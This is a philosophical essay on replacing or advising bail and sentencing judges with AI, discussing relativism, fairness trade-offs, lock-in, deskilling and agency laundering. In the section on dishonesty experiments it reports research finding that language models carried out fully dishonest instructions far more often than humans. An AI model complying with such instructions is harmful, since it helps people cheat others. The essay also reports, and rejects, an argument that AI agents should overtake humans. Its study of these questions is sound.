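Legislatures were setting the standard for judges long before there were computers. A statute that makes detention compulsory for a certain charge, for example, imposes one standard on every defendant and judge in the jurisdiction. If imposing a single standard removed the relative character of morality, such statutes would already have removed it.

Statutes don't stop people from judging, either. The man's sister can think that the law is unjust, and she could think the same of a program. Premise 3 therefore needs a psychological explanation of why people who no longer make decisions stop having views about them. Judges who never hear another bail case may stop having views about bail. This seems less likely for defendants, their families, or voters who read about a notorious order. Relativism is a theory of what makes judgements correct, so it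 doesn't explain when people make them.

Defenders of the argument can say that a program fixes more than a statute does, because legislators leave words such as "serious risk" for judges to interpret, while a program may settle every case exactly. This is a fair point, but it raises an institutional question about how much discretion a rule leaves and how easily people can change it later. Someone who thinks moral truth is absolute has as much reason to ask that question as a relativist.

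### Is a loss of variety bad?

Suppose premise 3 is true after all, and machine judges would leave fewer moral standards in use. According to premise 5, this would be bad. But if premise 1 is right, premise 5 is correct only relative to a standard, like any other moral judgement. Replacing forty judges' thresholds with one may be an improvement by a standard that prizes equal treatment, but it is a loss by one that prizes individual conscience or local self-government.

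A relativist can still oppose machine judges by her own standard, just as she can oppose torture. But she can't offer relativism itself as a reason that should persuade everyone. The claim that everyone ought to protect moral variety sounds like an absolute moral claim, which premise 1 rules out.

Realists may not regret the loss. Few people wish that more moral codes still permitted slavery, and a realist can describe the spread of agreement against it as moral progress. Some hope that machines will bring more progress of this kind. *Rage against the authority machines* reports Dietrich's argument that artificial agents will be so much better than us at moral reasoning that we should let them multiply and finally overtake us. Realists can reject this argument and still prefer agreement on the truth to disagreement about it.

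However, agreement is progress only if people agree on the right thing, and installing the same program in every court is no evidence that they do. Agreement among ten judges is some reason to believe their view if they reached it independently, but ten courts running the same program provide only one opinion. The usual ways of building such programs also do not aim at moral truth. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) criticises Delphi, a model trained on crowdsourced moral judgements, because it can only approximate the judgements of the people who supplied them. Delphi will therefore probably repeat any mistakes those people made.

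LaCroix, writing about attempts to measure how ethical AI systems are, finds that AI researchers often assume without saying so that ethics is objective. Even if it is, we may not know what the objective answers are. *AI Moral Enhancement* objects that proposals for an AI oracle presume we already know many things we are still working out. A realist who takes this seriously has a good reason to keep several standards in use for now, because people with different standards may notice each other's mistakes. I think this argument keeps most of what is attractive in the original one without relying on relativism.

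### Hard choices and commitment

Other arguments for keeping people involved don't depend on relativism either. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, objects to "ethics machines" that direct our behaviour. If we followed them, our reasons for acting well would always come from outside us, and we would lose autonomy even if the machine's standard were the true one. But this argument is about people governing their own lives. It has less force in court, where a defendant has to obey someone else's decision whether a judge or a program makes it.

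Ruth Chang's work on hard choices is a more promising starting point. Suppose that a court has convicted the man of the burglary, and the judge must choose between four months in prison and a two-year community order. Prison better reflects how serious the crime was, while the community order lets him keep his job. After careful thought, she finds that neither sentence is better overall. Now suppose that he could serve the prison term close to his sister's home, which would make it a slightly better sentence than before. If the two options had been equally good, this improvement should make prison the better choice. The judge may reasonably find that it doesn't, in which case they weren't equally good. Chang calls such options "on a par".

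Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this is a problem for machine learning, which needs a single number to aim at. Let *u* be the number that a program gives each sentence, *A* the prison term, *A*⁺ the improved prison term and *B* the community order. Since neither *A* nor *B* is better, the program has to set *u*(*A*) = *u*(*B*). Since *A*⁺ is better than *A*, it has to set *u*(*A*⁺) > *u*(*A*). It follows that

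*u*(*A*⁺) > *u*(*B*),

so the program must rank the improved prison term above the community order, which is exactly what the judge denied. No other choice of numbers avoids this.

One objection is that the judge just doesn't know which sentence is better. Chang answers with an example about dessert. Someone who has tasted both the apple pie and the lemon sorbet knows how much she likes each, yet she may find that neither tastes better, even if whipped cream is added to the pie. The example is persuasive because the diner is the authority on her own tastes, but a judge isn't an authority on justice in that way. Some sentencing choices may really be on a par, but it is much harder to rule out that the judge has missed something.

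When options are on a par, Chang thinks we can create a reason by committing ourselves to one of them, putting our will behind some feature of it. The judge might commit herself to giving a young man's job the benefit of the doubt. She could also drift, choosing an option without standing behind it. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts tossing a coin, which is closely related to drifting, under uncertainty, but never as a way to settle a hard choice on its merits. Cox's judge tossed a coin because he found two theories equally credible. He was uncertain, so Chang could excuse him, but she couldn't excuse a judge who tossed a coin knowing that the options were on a par.

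A program that predicts what most people would say doesn't commit to anything either. According to *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the legal scholar Robert Post compares AI decisions to those of a jury that avoids its responsibility by reflecting public opinion instead of judging for itself.

Goodman's main example is the choice of what fairness means, and a bail court faces a version of that choice. Suppose a risk score gives every defendant either 20% or 60%, and each figure is accurate in both the north and the south of a city. The court jails everyone who scores 60%.

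| Per 100 defendants | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 60%, jailed | 50 | 25 |
| Score of 20%, released | 50 | 75 |
| Would not fail if released | 60 | 70 |
| Jailed although they would not fail | 20 | 10 |
| Share of harmless defendants jailed | 33% | 14% |

The score means the same thing in both places, which satisfies one idea of fairness. But a harmless defendant from the north is more than twice as likely to go to jail as one from the south, which violates another. The court could equalise these rates by using different thresholds in the two areas, but it would then treat people with the same score differently. Goodman cites a proof by Kleinberg and his colleagues that conditions like these generally can't all be met at once.

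Goodman concludes that the competing definitions of fairness are on a par and that only people, as moral agents, can commit to one. But the proof shows only that we have to choose between them. One definition might still be better for bail, and people might disagree about it because some of them are mistaken.

Even if Goodman is right, it doesn't follow that systems should only advise. He says that people should commit to a conception of fairness, which an AI system can then apply, and that many decisions now made by people should go to AI. A legislature could therefore make the commitment once and leave individual cases to a program. Chang wants people to step in when a particular choice proves hard, but she rejects a ban on machines that decide. She doubts that any government could enforce one, and points out that banking algorithms have for years decided who qualifies for a mortgage.

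Commitment is also more awkward in a courtroom than in Chang's examples of choosing a career or a place to live. If I commit myself to life in the country, I am the one who has to live there. If one judge commits herself to protecting jobs and another to marking the seriousness of burglary, two similar men get different sentences because of commitments that neither of them made. A court could avoid the disparity by treating the first judge's commitment as a precedent, but most defendants would still be living with a choice that someone else made.

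### When every judge hears the same adviser

Premise 6 says that people go on judging from their own standards if the system only advises. This is less certain when every judge gets the same advice. Suppose that a program recommends detention above a threshold *T*, and that a judge whose own threshold is *t* moves some fraction *w* of the way towards it. Her new threshold is

*t*′ = (1 − *w*)*t* + *wT*.

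With *T* at 30% and *w* at one half, the judges who started at 25% and 40% move to 27.5% and 35%, and the gap between them shrinks from 15 points to 7.5. If *w* is 0.9, they move to 29.5% and 31%, and both would now jail a man with a score of 33%, whom only one of them would have jailed before. If *w* is 1, their orders are the same as if the program had issued them. The judges keep their full legal authority throughout, so the difference between advising and deciding depends on the size of *w*, which is an empirical matter.

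A court can reduce the pull towards one standard by giving its judges percentages instead of recommendations. An adviser set to each judge's own values would also have a different *T* for each judge. The court could also provide several advisers. *AI Moral Enhancement* proposes a modular system of several AI mentors instead of a single oracle. It builds on a suggestion by Lara and Deckers for a Socratic program, which would question the user's reasoning and supply evidence rather than say which action fits a given set of values. Several mentors would help only if they differed on more than details. If the court built them all on language models that favour fairness over loyalty, as the models in the 2026 experiments did, they might still push every judge the same way on the main question.

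Less variety doesn't always mean less judgement, though. Giubilini and Savulescu think that ethical relativism is indefensible, and they describe their relativistic adviser as a first step away from it. The adviser might lead people to change their principles by showing them what those principles imply, and Giubilini and Savulescu hope that it would eventually work as a persuader too. Suppose it showed the judge with the 25% threshold how many harmless men she was jailing, and on reflection she moved to 40%. If her colleagues also moved to 40%, the court would have one standard instead of several, and each judge would have reached it by her own judgement.

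## Whether automation fixes one moral standard in place

Judges who all settle on a threshold of 40% after thinking about it can change their minds next year, but a program that issues every order keeps the same threshold until someone alters it. Automation might therefore replace many judges' standards with one and then keep that one from changing.

### Three judges and one program

Suppose a bail court has three judges, who detain defendants when the risk of failure exceeds 20%, 35% and 50% respectively. The court replaces them with a program that uses the 35% threshold. To compare the results, imagine 100 defendants, one at each percentage point of risk from 1% to 100%, and assume for now that the risk scores are accurate.

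| Who decides | Detains above | Released | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 20% | 20 | 2.1 |
| Middle judge | 35% | 35 | 6.3 |
| Lenient judge | 50% | 50 | 12.8 |
| Average of the three judges | | 35 | 7.1 |
| Program | 35% | 35 | 6.3 |

The program releases as many people as the judges did on average, but not always the same people. The choice of judge mattered for only 30 of the 100 defendants, those with risks from 21% to 50%. If the court assigned cases at random, a man with a 30% risk had a one-in-three chance of going to jail, because only the strict judge would have detained him, but the program always releases him. A man with a 40% risk had a one-in-three chance of going home, but the program always jails him. Equal treatment helps 15 of the 30 and hurts the other 15. It also slightly reduces the expected number of failures, because the court no longer jails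 some defendants while releasing riskier ones.

But the judges' disagreement could have shown that the threshold was wrong. Suppose the scores predict that 6 or 7 of the 15 people with scores from 36% to 50% will fail if released, but only 2 actually would. The lenient judge releases all 15, so the court can see that the scores are probably too high in that range. The program releases none of them, so the court never gets that evidence.

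Disagreement can also bring out moral reasons. The lenient judge might explain that most defendants lose their jobs if they spend a few weeks in jail. If the prosecutor appeals, a higher court has to say what counts as a "serious risk". Defence lawyers could still appeal against the program's orders, but they could no longer point to another judge in the same court who would have decided differently.

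Learning this way harms the people whom the strict judge jails. The court may never compare the judges' results, and all three may be wrong.

### Twenty-one magistrates in Houston

Real judges differ in more ways than a single number can capture. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied misdemeanour bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, where a magistrate either grants a personal bond, which lets the defendant go home without paying anything in advance, or sets a secured bond, which requires money first. In the 22,361 usable cases from 2020 to 2025, 21 magistrates refused a personal bond 82.5% of the time.

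The researchers tried to describe each magistrate with a small decision tree, a flowchart of questions such as whether the defendant is 24 or younger. Different trees often fit the same magistrate's record about equally well, so the researchers collected all the good ones. About 18% of the decisions contradicted every good tree. The researchers read the records of 100 such cases and traced them all to mistakes on forms, events in other counties that the data omitted, or details that came up at the hearing. They then removed the decisions that no good tree explained and fitted one tree to each magistrate's remaining decisions. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree at most five levels deep matched at least 85% of those decisions.

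This is weaker evidence of rule-following than it sounds. A tree that matches 85% of the remaining decisions, and none of the 18% that the researchers removed, matches only about 70% of the total. Some of the removed cases are also the kind that defenders of discretion have in mind. In two family assault cases with similar records, one defendant got a personal bond and the other, in the more violent case, did not. The data did not record how severe an assault was.

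The study has stronger evidence that the magistrates follow different rules. Age was among the 15 most useful features for predicting each of the 21 magistrates' decisions, and the number of previous warrants was among them for 19. Whether the defendant was African American was among them for 12, which doesn't prove that those magistrates considered race, because race may be correlated with something missing from the data. Trees fitted to one magistrate often predicted another's decisions badly. For defendants aged 24 or younger, who include the 24-year-old man at our bail hearing, the trees for two of the magistrates made different predictions 94% of the time.

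Manchanda and colleagues also matched similar cases. The same magistrate ruled the same way on two similar defendants about 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. The researchers call 55% close to random guessing. But when 82.5% of all rulings go one way, two rulings picked at random will match about 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²), so these figures probably depend on how the researchers sampled the cases. The gap between them is more informative, because it suggests each magistrate has a fairly stable approach that the others don't share.

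*The Judge Variable* (2025) treats differences between judges as stable and measurable, and criticises legal prediction research for assuming they are flaws to engineer away. Stability makes the differences easier to study, but it doesn't make them fair, since a young man may still be jailed because his case went to a magistrate who reliably jails young men. The variation becomes useful if someone compares the outcomes, asks the magistrates for their reasons and tries to work out who is right.

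### Do language models agree more than people do?

Recent evidence suggests that different language models mostly don't disagree as much as the magistrates do, even though they lack the written threshold that makes a simpler program uniform. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), people and models answered 25 questions about what is legally reasonable. The models' answers clustered tightly, while people's varied far more, even when the typical answers were similar. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) also found much more disagreement among people than among models, across different model families, settings and wordings of the prompt. If these findings hold, a country whose courts bought models from several companies might end up with roughly one standard. Judges have similar training and may disagree less than other people, although the federal judges in Posner and Saran's second experiment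 split almost evenly where GPT-5 always followed the law.

Models can also turn a majority view into a unanimous one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, describes work on the Moral Machine dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. Larger models almost always chose the outcomes that most people preferred, whereas people's own choices were more mixed. In our court, two of the three judges would release a man with a 30% risk. A model that behaved this way would release every such man, and nobody would hear the third judge's objection.

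In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo (2025) compared models with people on 1,618 real moral dilemmas. The models reproduced people's judgements only when people largely agreed, and their reasons drew on a narrower set of values. Giving the models samples from profiles of human values improved the match by 64.3%, so this uniformity isn't inevitable. It's less clear that a court could use this method, because drawing different values for each defendant would make the outcome depend on chance, as it already does when it depends on which judge is sitting.

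However, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different companies gave systematically different weights to broad kinds of moral concern, and that more capable models differed more from the average answers of a US sample. The paper describes these results as preliminary.

A single model may not treat like cases alike either. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) varied demographic and other details of Chinese court cases and found that the outputs changed for about 18% of the case documents. The biases often resembled those of human judges. For example, when gender significantly affected a model's sentences, women generally got lighter ones. A court that adopted such a model might lose its judges' disagreements without gaining the consistency it wanted.

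### Codified and equitable justice

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), the legal scholars Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman consider how automation could change what people want from courts. They contrast two ideals. Equitable justice relies on discretionary moral judgement about the individual case, while codified justice applies standard procedures in the same way to everyone. Legal systems have long combined the two, and codified justice is older than AI. Examples noted in a review of the article on the legal site Jotwell include the US federal sentencing guidelines and the grids officials use to award disability benefits.

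Re and Solow-Niederman think new technology can change the law's values, which they call value updating, although people often assume that only the rules serving those values change. AI is suited to codified justice because it is cheap, fast and apparently impartial. As courts use it more, people may come to expect uniform decisions, see discretion as a source of error, and so want more AI. Courts may also pay more attention to recorded facts, such as earlier arrests, and less to things that are hard to measure, such as remorse.

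They fear that legislatures would eventually rewrite the law to suit the machines. Some definitions of murder require that the killer acted with a "malignant heart", which is partly a moral question. If a program could deal accurately with everything measurable in a murder case, asking people to judge the defendant's heart might start to seem like a waste of time. A legislature could then remove the moral element from the definition of murder, just as it could replace "serious risk" in the bail statute with "a score above 35%". After that, nobody could complain that the program misapplied the law, because the law would have been rewritten to match what the program does.

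The Jotwell review gives an example from football. Referees can now consult video, which generally settles whether a goal was scored but is only advisory on penalties and sendings-off. The reviewer suggests that even as advice, video may push referees away from their sense of what is fair and towards the letter of the rules. Re and Solow-Niederman expect this kind of change in courts, though they don't claim it is inevitable.

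They predict how people will react, and their prediction could come true without being bad news. If people saw how differently the Houston magistrates treat 24-year-olds and began to care more about consistency, they might have learned something. Re and Solow-Niederman accept that losing faith in human judges can be desirable when it reflects the truth about those judges.

### When the orders stay the same

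Blass's *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* explains why defenders of automation can't promise that nothing else would need to change if a program made exactly the decisions today's judges would make. Computer scientists call two systems behaviourally equivalent if an observer can't tell them apart by what they do, so equivalence depends on what the observer can see. A child who takes a clean glass from the cupboard doesn't know whether a parent washed it by hand or used the dishwasher, but the parent does.

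In the three-judge example, an official who only counts releases would see the same average, 35 per hundred, before and after the court installs the program. A defendant with a 40% risk would notice the change at once, and so would an appeal court that relied on conflicting rulings to identify unsettled questions.

Blass gives an example of such a side effect from the US Supreme Court. Each justice's clerks used to write their own memo on every petition asking the Court to hear a case. Now many justices share the same memos. Every petition still gets a memo, and those justices still receive it, but some people think the change has reduced the number of cases the Court takes. One reader may have missed what several readers working separately would have caught, although Blass doesn't claim to have shown this.

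People also change their behaviour in response to a new system. Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 to reduce disparities between judges' sentences. Blass says that it unexpectedly led most defendants to take plea deals, because they no longer wanted to risk a trial and a sentence under the new guidelines. Guilty pleas were common before the Act, so the Act can't explain all of them, but defendants and prosecutors do respond to predictable sentences. If the bail threshold were known to be 35%, a prosecutor might add a minor charge to raise a defendant's score from 33% to 36%.

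A judge and a program can also issue the same orders for different reasons. Machidon and Centa Strahovnik (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared people's and models' judgements on 500 moral questions. The models often agreed with the majority's verdict but gave different weight to things like harm, promises and what people deserve. Suppose that our judge and a program both release a man who cares for his mother, the judge because jailing him would hurt the mother and the program because carers rarely abscond. If the next carer has bought a one-way ticket abroad, the judge still has a reason to release him, but the program no longer does. Anyone who had compared only their earlier orders would have thought that they applied the same standard.

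Today's reasons may also be incomplete. *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (van Grunsven, 2026) draws on Iris Murdoch's view that morality depends partly on how well we perceive a situation. A judge who has heard from many carers may begin to see their parents as people her orders affect. A program that copied her earlier orders would keep repeating that omission.

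### Lock-in

Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, argues that turning legal rules into software gives them a new kind of permanence, which she calls technological–legal lock-in. Bureaucratic inertia and lobbying can make the software as hard to change as a statute. The software is also less visible than a statute, so people who work with it may come to think of its limits as natural. A model trained on old cases needs new data to keep up with changing values, and someone has to pay for the retraining.

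Letting judges override the system may not solve this. Crootof points out that overrides are meant for unusual cases, whereas a change in social values makes the system's ordinary results seem unfair. Suppose people come to believe that courts should jail only defendants whose risk is above 50%. A judge who agreed would have to override the system for 15 of every 100 defendants, and her superiors might conclude that she was refusing to use it.

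Automation may lock in a standard that no legislature chose. In an experiment that Crootof describes, groups of programmers wrote software to enforce the same New York speed limits. Programs written to follow the letter of the law issued an average of about 498 tickets, while those written to follow its intent averaged 1.5 for the same driving.

Lock-in can be useful. Crootof compares it to Odysseus's choice to be lashed to the mast, and to constitutions, which are deliberately hard to amend. A country might reasonably want to make a ban on using race in bail decisions hard to remove.

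Defenders of automation can also reply, with good reason, that a program can be much easier to correct than a judge. Manchanda and colleagues, who don't want to replace judges, say that people can test a public formula on huge numbers of cases, argue about whether it is fair and fix it. Appeal courts, by contrast, usually defer to a judge's ruling. If a legislature raised the program's threshold from 35% to 40% after a public debate, 5 more of every 100 defendants would go home, starting the next morning. Volokh has proposed replacing AI judges every three years to keep up with changing legal values.

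Human law can also be slow to change. Courts follow precedent, and Crootof acknowledges that the common law already has a conservative bent. Harris County used to set bail for misdemeanours by a rigid schedule that tied release to whether the defendant could pay. The reforms of 2019 took several years of federal litigation, a delay that no algorithm caused.

I think these replies show that automation doesn't have to fix a standard permanently, but they depend on someone noticing when the standard is wrong and having the power to change it. A single threshold also makes bad changes easier. After one notorious crime, a legislature could lower it to 10%, and releases would immediately fall from 35 to 10 per hundred. Judges who had to interpret "serious risk" probably wouldn't all change their decisions as much or as quickly.

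A court could keep some of the evidence that judges' disagreement used to provide by sending a random 5% of cases to the three judges, without showing them the program's orders. Of every 1,000 defendants, 50 would go before a judge, and the choice of judge would matter to about 15 of them, compared with 300 under the old arrangement. On average, the judges would jail two or three people the program would have released, and release about as many it would have jailed. The court could avoid the extra jailings by letting the judge's order count only when it favoured release, and it would still find out what happens when it releases people with scores above 35%.

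## Whether delegation weakens moral agency

Judges may lose the skill of moral judgement when they stop using it. Sending a random 5% of cases to the three judges would help only if they still judged well, and each would hear roughly a twentieth of the bail cases she used to. People who say that delegation weakens moral agency often confuse the fear of lost skill with two others. One is that officials will use the program to avoid answering for what they do. The other is that citizens will no longer have any part in decisions that bind them.

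The three fears need separate arguments and evidence. A judge can blame the program for an order she wanted all along without having lost any skill. If she hasn't heard a bail case for ten years, she may have lost much of her skill and freely admit it. We can't learn from either situation whether the man's sister has any say in what happens to him.

### Practice and practical wisdom

The term "deskilling" originally described factory workers losing a craft to machines. The philosopher Shannon Vallor applied the idea to morality in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). She argues that people learn to notice what matters and respond well to it through practice in situations that require both. If machines take over those situations, people lose the practice. Her examples include autonomous weapons and robots that care for elderly people. Vallor thinks virtue requires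 moral skill, though skill alone isn't enough, since a con artist may read people's feelings very well. A judge who kept her good intentions but became less able to notice what matters would therefore be a worse judge.

The argument that delegation weakens moral agency draws on Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and to do it. A generous person gives the right amount to the right cause at the right time. No rule tells her how much that is, so she has to weigh what she owes this month, what she has already given and whether the charity is honest. Aristotle thought people acquire this ability much as they acquire a craft, through practice. If he was right, a program that did the weighing for people could make them worse at it even if all its answers were correct. People who weigh fewer competing claims at work might also get worse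 at weighing them at home, though this is speculative, since many skills don't transfer well between settings.

Lois Forer, a judge in Pennsylvania, faced a related problem when she sentenced a man who had robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. He had lost his job and panicked about feeding his family. She gave him eleven months, less than the minimum, and let him work during the day and return to jail at night. The prosecution appealed, and a higher court required the minimum. Forer imposed it and resigned. The law had taken away her discretion, but she still had her skill, which is presumably why the minimum sentence troubled her. If the Aristotelian argument is right, a later judge who has only ever applied the minimum would lack the skill as well, and this loss would be harder to see because the judge wouldn't notice anything wrong with the sentence.

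Practice doesn't guarantee improvement, though. Aristotle remarked that people become bad builders by building badly. Bail judges get poor feedback, because they never learn whether a defendant they jailed would have come back to court. The 21 Houston magistrates had plenty of practice, but their stable habits still often contradicted one another.

A court that uses a program to decide cases still needs people who can tell when the program is wrong, choose its threshold, hear appeals and take over when it breaks down. Judges' skill therefore matters even if the program decides better than they do and defendants don't care whether they keep that skill. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation tends to leave people the hardest parts of a job while removing the practice that would prepare them for those parts. Wu's proposal to give routine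 cases to machines and hard ones to judges could have this effect. To keep judges in practice, a court could require them to decide some cases without help, much as pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators.

### What happened to experienced endoscopists

The closest measurement of such a loss comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI tool that highlights suspicious spots on the screen, and used it in only some examinations. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in the *Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points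 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This is the right comparison for a claim about deskilling, because it measures what the doctors could do without help. But the study was observational, and the patients in the two periods were different people. The centres also got busier, going from 795 examinations in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI. Tired doctors might find fewer adenomas whether or not they have used AI.

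The result transfers only partly to courts. Spotting an adenoma depends mostly on visual attention, and a biopsy can show whether the doctor was right. If a judge jails more people after a year of using a program, she may have become worse at judging or changed her mind about how much risk is acceptable. The study is more relevant to the parts of her work that depend on attention, such as noticing that a letter came back undelivered. It should also worry supporters of decision support, because the tool only advised the doctors. If advice alone can weaken a skill, keeping the final decision with a judge doesn't protect her from deskilling.

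There seems to be no comparable study of judges. The closest evidence may come from US federal sentencing, where the guidelines were binding until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. The legal scholar Crystal Yang found that judges appointed after the change departed from the guidelines more often than judges who had sentenced under the binding version. Years of following rules may have weakened the earlier judges' ability to decide for themselves. They may equally have come to agree with the guidelines, or stayed close to them as a familiar starting point. Departing from the guidelines more often also doesn't necessarily mean judging better.

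### Clerks, guidelines and spare time

Judges already delegate a great deal. Clerks summarise files and draft opinions, and guidelines narrow the range of sentences, yet few people conclude that judges are no longer moral agents. This is a good reply to the claim that delegation as such destroys agency, but a weaker reply to the worry about deskilling, because a clerk who drafts an opinion is practising judgement herself, and some clerks become judges. When a program writes the draft, nobody gets that practice. Guidelines are more like a program in this respect, and Forer's resignation suggests that rules of this kind can do real harm.

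Automation could also give judges more time to judge well. If the program released the 24 lowest-risk defendants, as in the earlier example, the judge might learn more from 16 proper hearings than from 40 hurried ones. Vallor allows for this possibility, which she calls moral upskilling.

But the judge benefits only if the court lets her keep the time she saves. If 60% of defendants never reach her, the court could assign her 100 instead of 40, and she would still hear 40 at three minutes each. She would also see only the riskier defendants and might lose her sense of what an ordinary defendant is like.

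### How a court can launder its agency

Suppose a chief judge wants to jail more defendants but doesn't want to defend this policy in public. She sets the bail program's threshold at 20% and announces that a neutral system now assesses everyone. The man with the 30% score goes to jail. When his sister asks why, the chief judge says the program rated him high risk.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, would call this agency laundering. A criminal launders money by mixing it with legal income so that nobody asks where it came from. Someone launders agency by mixing her own decision with the workings of a technology, a procedure or a committee, so that nobody asks her to explain it. Rubel and colleagues give five conditions, all of which hold here:

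| Condition | In the bail court |
|---|---|
| A person is morally responsible for some area of activity | The chief judge is responsible for bail policy |
| She ensures that something else helps to cause what happens there | The program produces the orders |
| She credits it with morally relevant qualities | She calls it neutral |
| This obscures how far she caused the result | The detention seems to follow from the man's score alone |
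| She therefore fails to account properly for what happens | The sister never learns who chose 20%, or why |

The last condition explains what is wrong with laundering. Rubel and colleagues think that being responsible for something means being open to demands for reasons. The chief judge has blocked such a demand, which would be wrong even if 20% were a defensible threshold. She could instead have announced that she chose 20% because she considers a failure on release four times as bad as a needless detention. She would still have delegated the orders to a program, but this would not have been laundering, because people could have disputed that weighting with her.

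People can launder their agency through other people as well as through computers. In Rubel and colleagues' model case, a university department chair wants to abolish a subject and appoints a committee that he knows will vote to do so. A court could use a human in the loop in the same way, by giving a magistrate three minutes to sign each order and then treating her signature as proof of careful review.

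They also apply the test to the Loomis case and conclude that the trial court did not launder its agency. As Rubel, Castro and Pham recount in *Algorithms and Autonomy*, the case began in 2013, when a man in a stolen car fired a shotgun into a house in Wisconsin. Eric Loomis denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, and COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned the scores at sentencing, but he also relied on the conduct behind the dismissed charges, which the plea agreement allowed him to consider, and on how Loomis had behaved under earlier supervision. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because these other factors supported it.

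Rubel and colleagues recognise that the judge may have been confabulating, giving his own reasons for a conclusion he had taken from COMPAS. His reasons would have hidden the program's influence, whereas in laundering the program hides the person's. Loomis would be no better off, since he would still have a false account of why he got his sentence. Requiring independent reasons stops judges from attributing the decision to the program, but it can't guarantee that they reached it independently.

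Officials may also argue that nobody is to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias claimed in 2004 that learning machines can create a "responsibility gap" because people are responsible only for what they control, and nobody fully controls what such a machine does. Berber (2023), in *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil*, doubts that people will close this gap in practice. A judge can say she trusted a system that experts had approved. The engineers can say they made it as accurate as they could, and the legislators can say it was less harmful than the alternative. When this many people contribute to a result, each can feel less responsible for it.

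Rubel and colleagues reply that claiming a responsibility gap can itself be a way of laundering agency, because someone chose to use the machine. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, make a similar point about government offices. They call arrangements in which responsibility disappears "ethics sinks", and trace them to choices about the design of the technology and the institution using it. Their remedy includes clear lines of human accountability and staff who can check that the system is working. Tracing responsibility to human choices seems right for the bail threshold, which somebody has to choose, but is less convincing for an error in a learned model that no reasonable test would have revealed.

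### Experiments on dishonesty and blame

People may behave worse when they can act through a machine. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting them. When they only had to choose a goal for the machine, somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit, 12% to 16% were honest. The vague goal apparently let people profit from a lie without having to tell the machine to lie.

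We can't apply these percentages to courts, because a die roll has a true answer, little was at stake, and judges don't earn more by jailing people. The difference between a rule and a goal is more useful. A chief judge who asks a software company for a program that "puts public safety first" sets a goal, while one who writes down a 20% threshold gives a rule. The experiments suggest that a court should make its officials write the rule. People in the experiments didn't always ask machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to, but language models were far more likely than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A clerk might therefore refuse an improper request that a program would follow.

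*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on blame in bail cases. Participants were US residents recruited online, and each read about eight real defendants from Florida. In one experiment (200 people in the analysis), either an AI program or a human adviser had advised the judge. In the other (194 people), either an AI program or a human judge had made the decision. Participants rated the adviser or decision-maker on several kinds of responsibility, on a scale from −3 to 3.

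Participants blamed AI programs and humans to a similar degree. They gave humans more of the responsibilities that come with a job, such as the task of protecting the defendant's rights, or the authority and skill to do it. They also praised human judges more than AI judges, by about 0.46 points. In both experiments, participants' strongest demand was for a justification, whether a human or an AI program had given the advice or made the decision.

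These results don't show that a judge can shift blame onto a program. In the first experiment, people rated the adviser but not the judge who took the advice, and people can blame a program without blaming the judge less. The judge also followed the advice in every case, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a judge overrides it. The participants were younger, better educated and more liberal than the US population, and rating a stranger in a survey is different from holding an official to account.

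### When handing over a choice is a relief

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that it is sometimes good for nobody to be responsible for a tragic choice, in which moral claims conflict and every option leaves one of them unmet. He borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who compared moral conflicts to choosing between two summer plans, where we may go on missing the one we gave up. Correcting a belief is different, because someone who thinks she married on a Friday and learns it was a Saturday drops the old belief without regret. If the judge jails a man because he has threatened a witness, even though he cares for his mother, the judge may be right but has still failed the mother.

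Danaher describes three ways of coping. People can persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, make the choice and live with it, or let someone else choose. Handing the choice to another person may only pass the distress to them, as it does when social media companies pay moderators to look at disturbing material all day. Today's machines feel no distress, as far as we know, but Danaher thinks we get the full benefit of delegating to them only if we don't then trace responsibility for the choice back to whoever delegated it.

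Danaher defends delegation only for choices that really are tragic, and only to reliable systems that take account of the competing claims. He also warns that people who delegate too often may let their moral agency waste away. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who let a machine allocate money between treatments are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even when the choice itself is painful. For example, two farmers who can't agree on how to divide a field do well to ask an arbitrator. He adds that it may be unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice. If so, a manager who delegates one isn't avoiding any responsibility she ought to bear.

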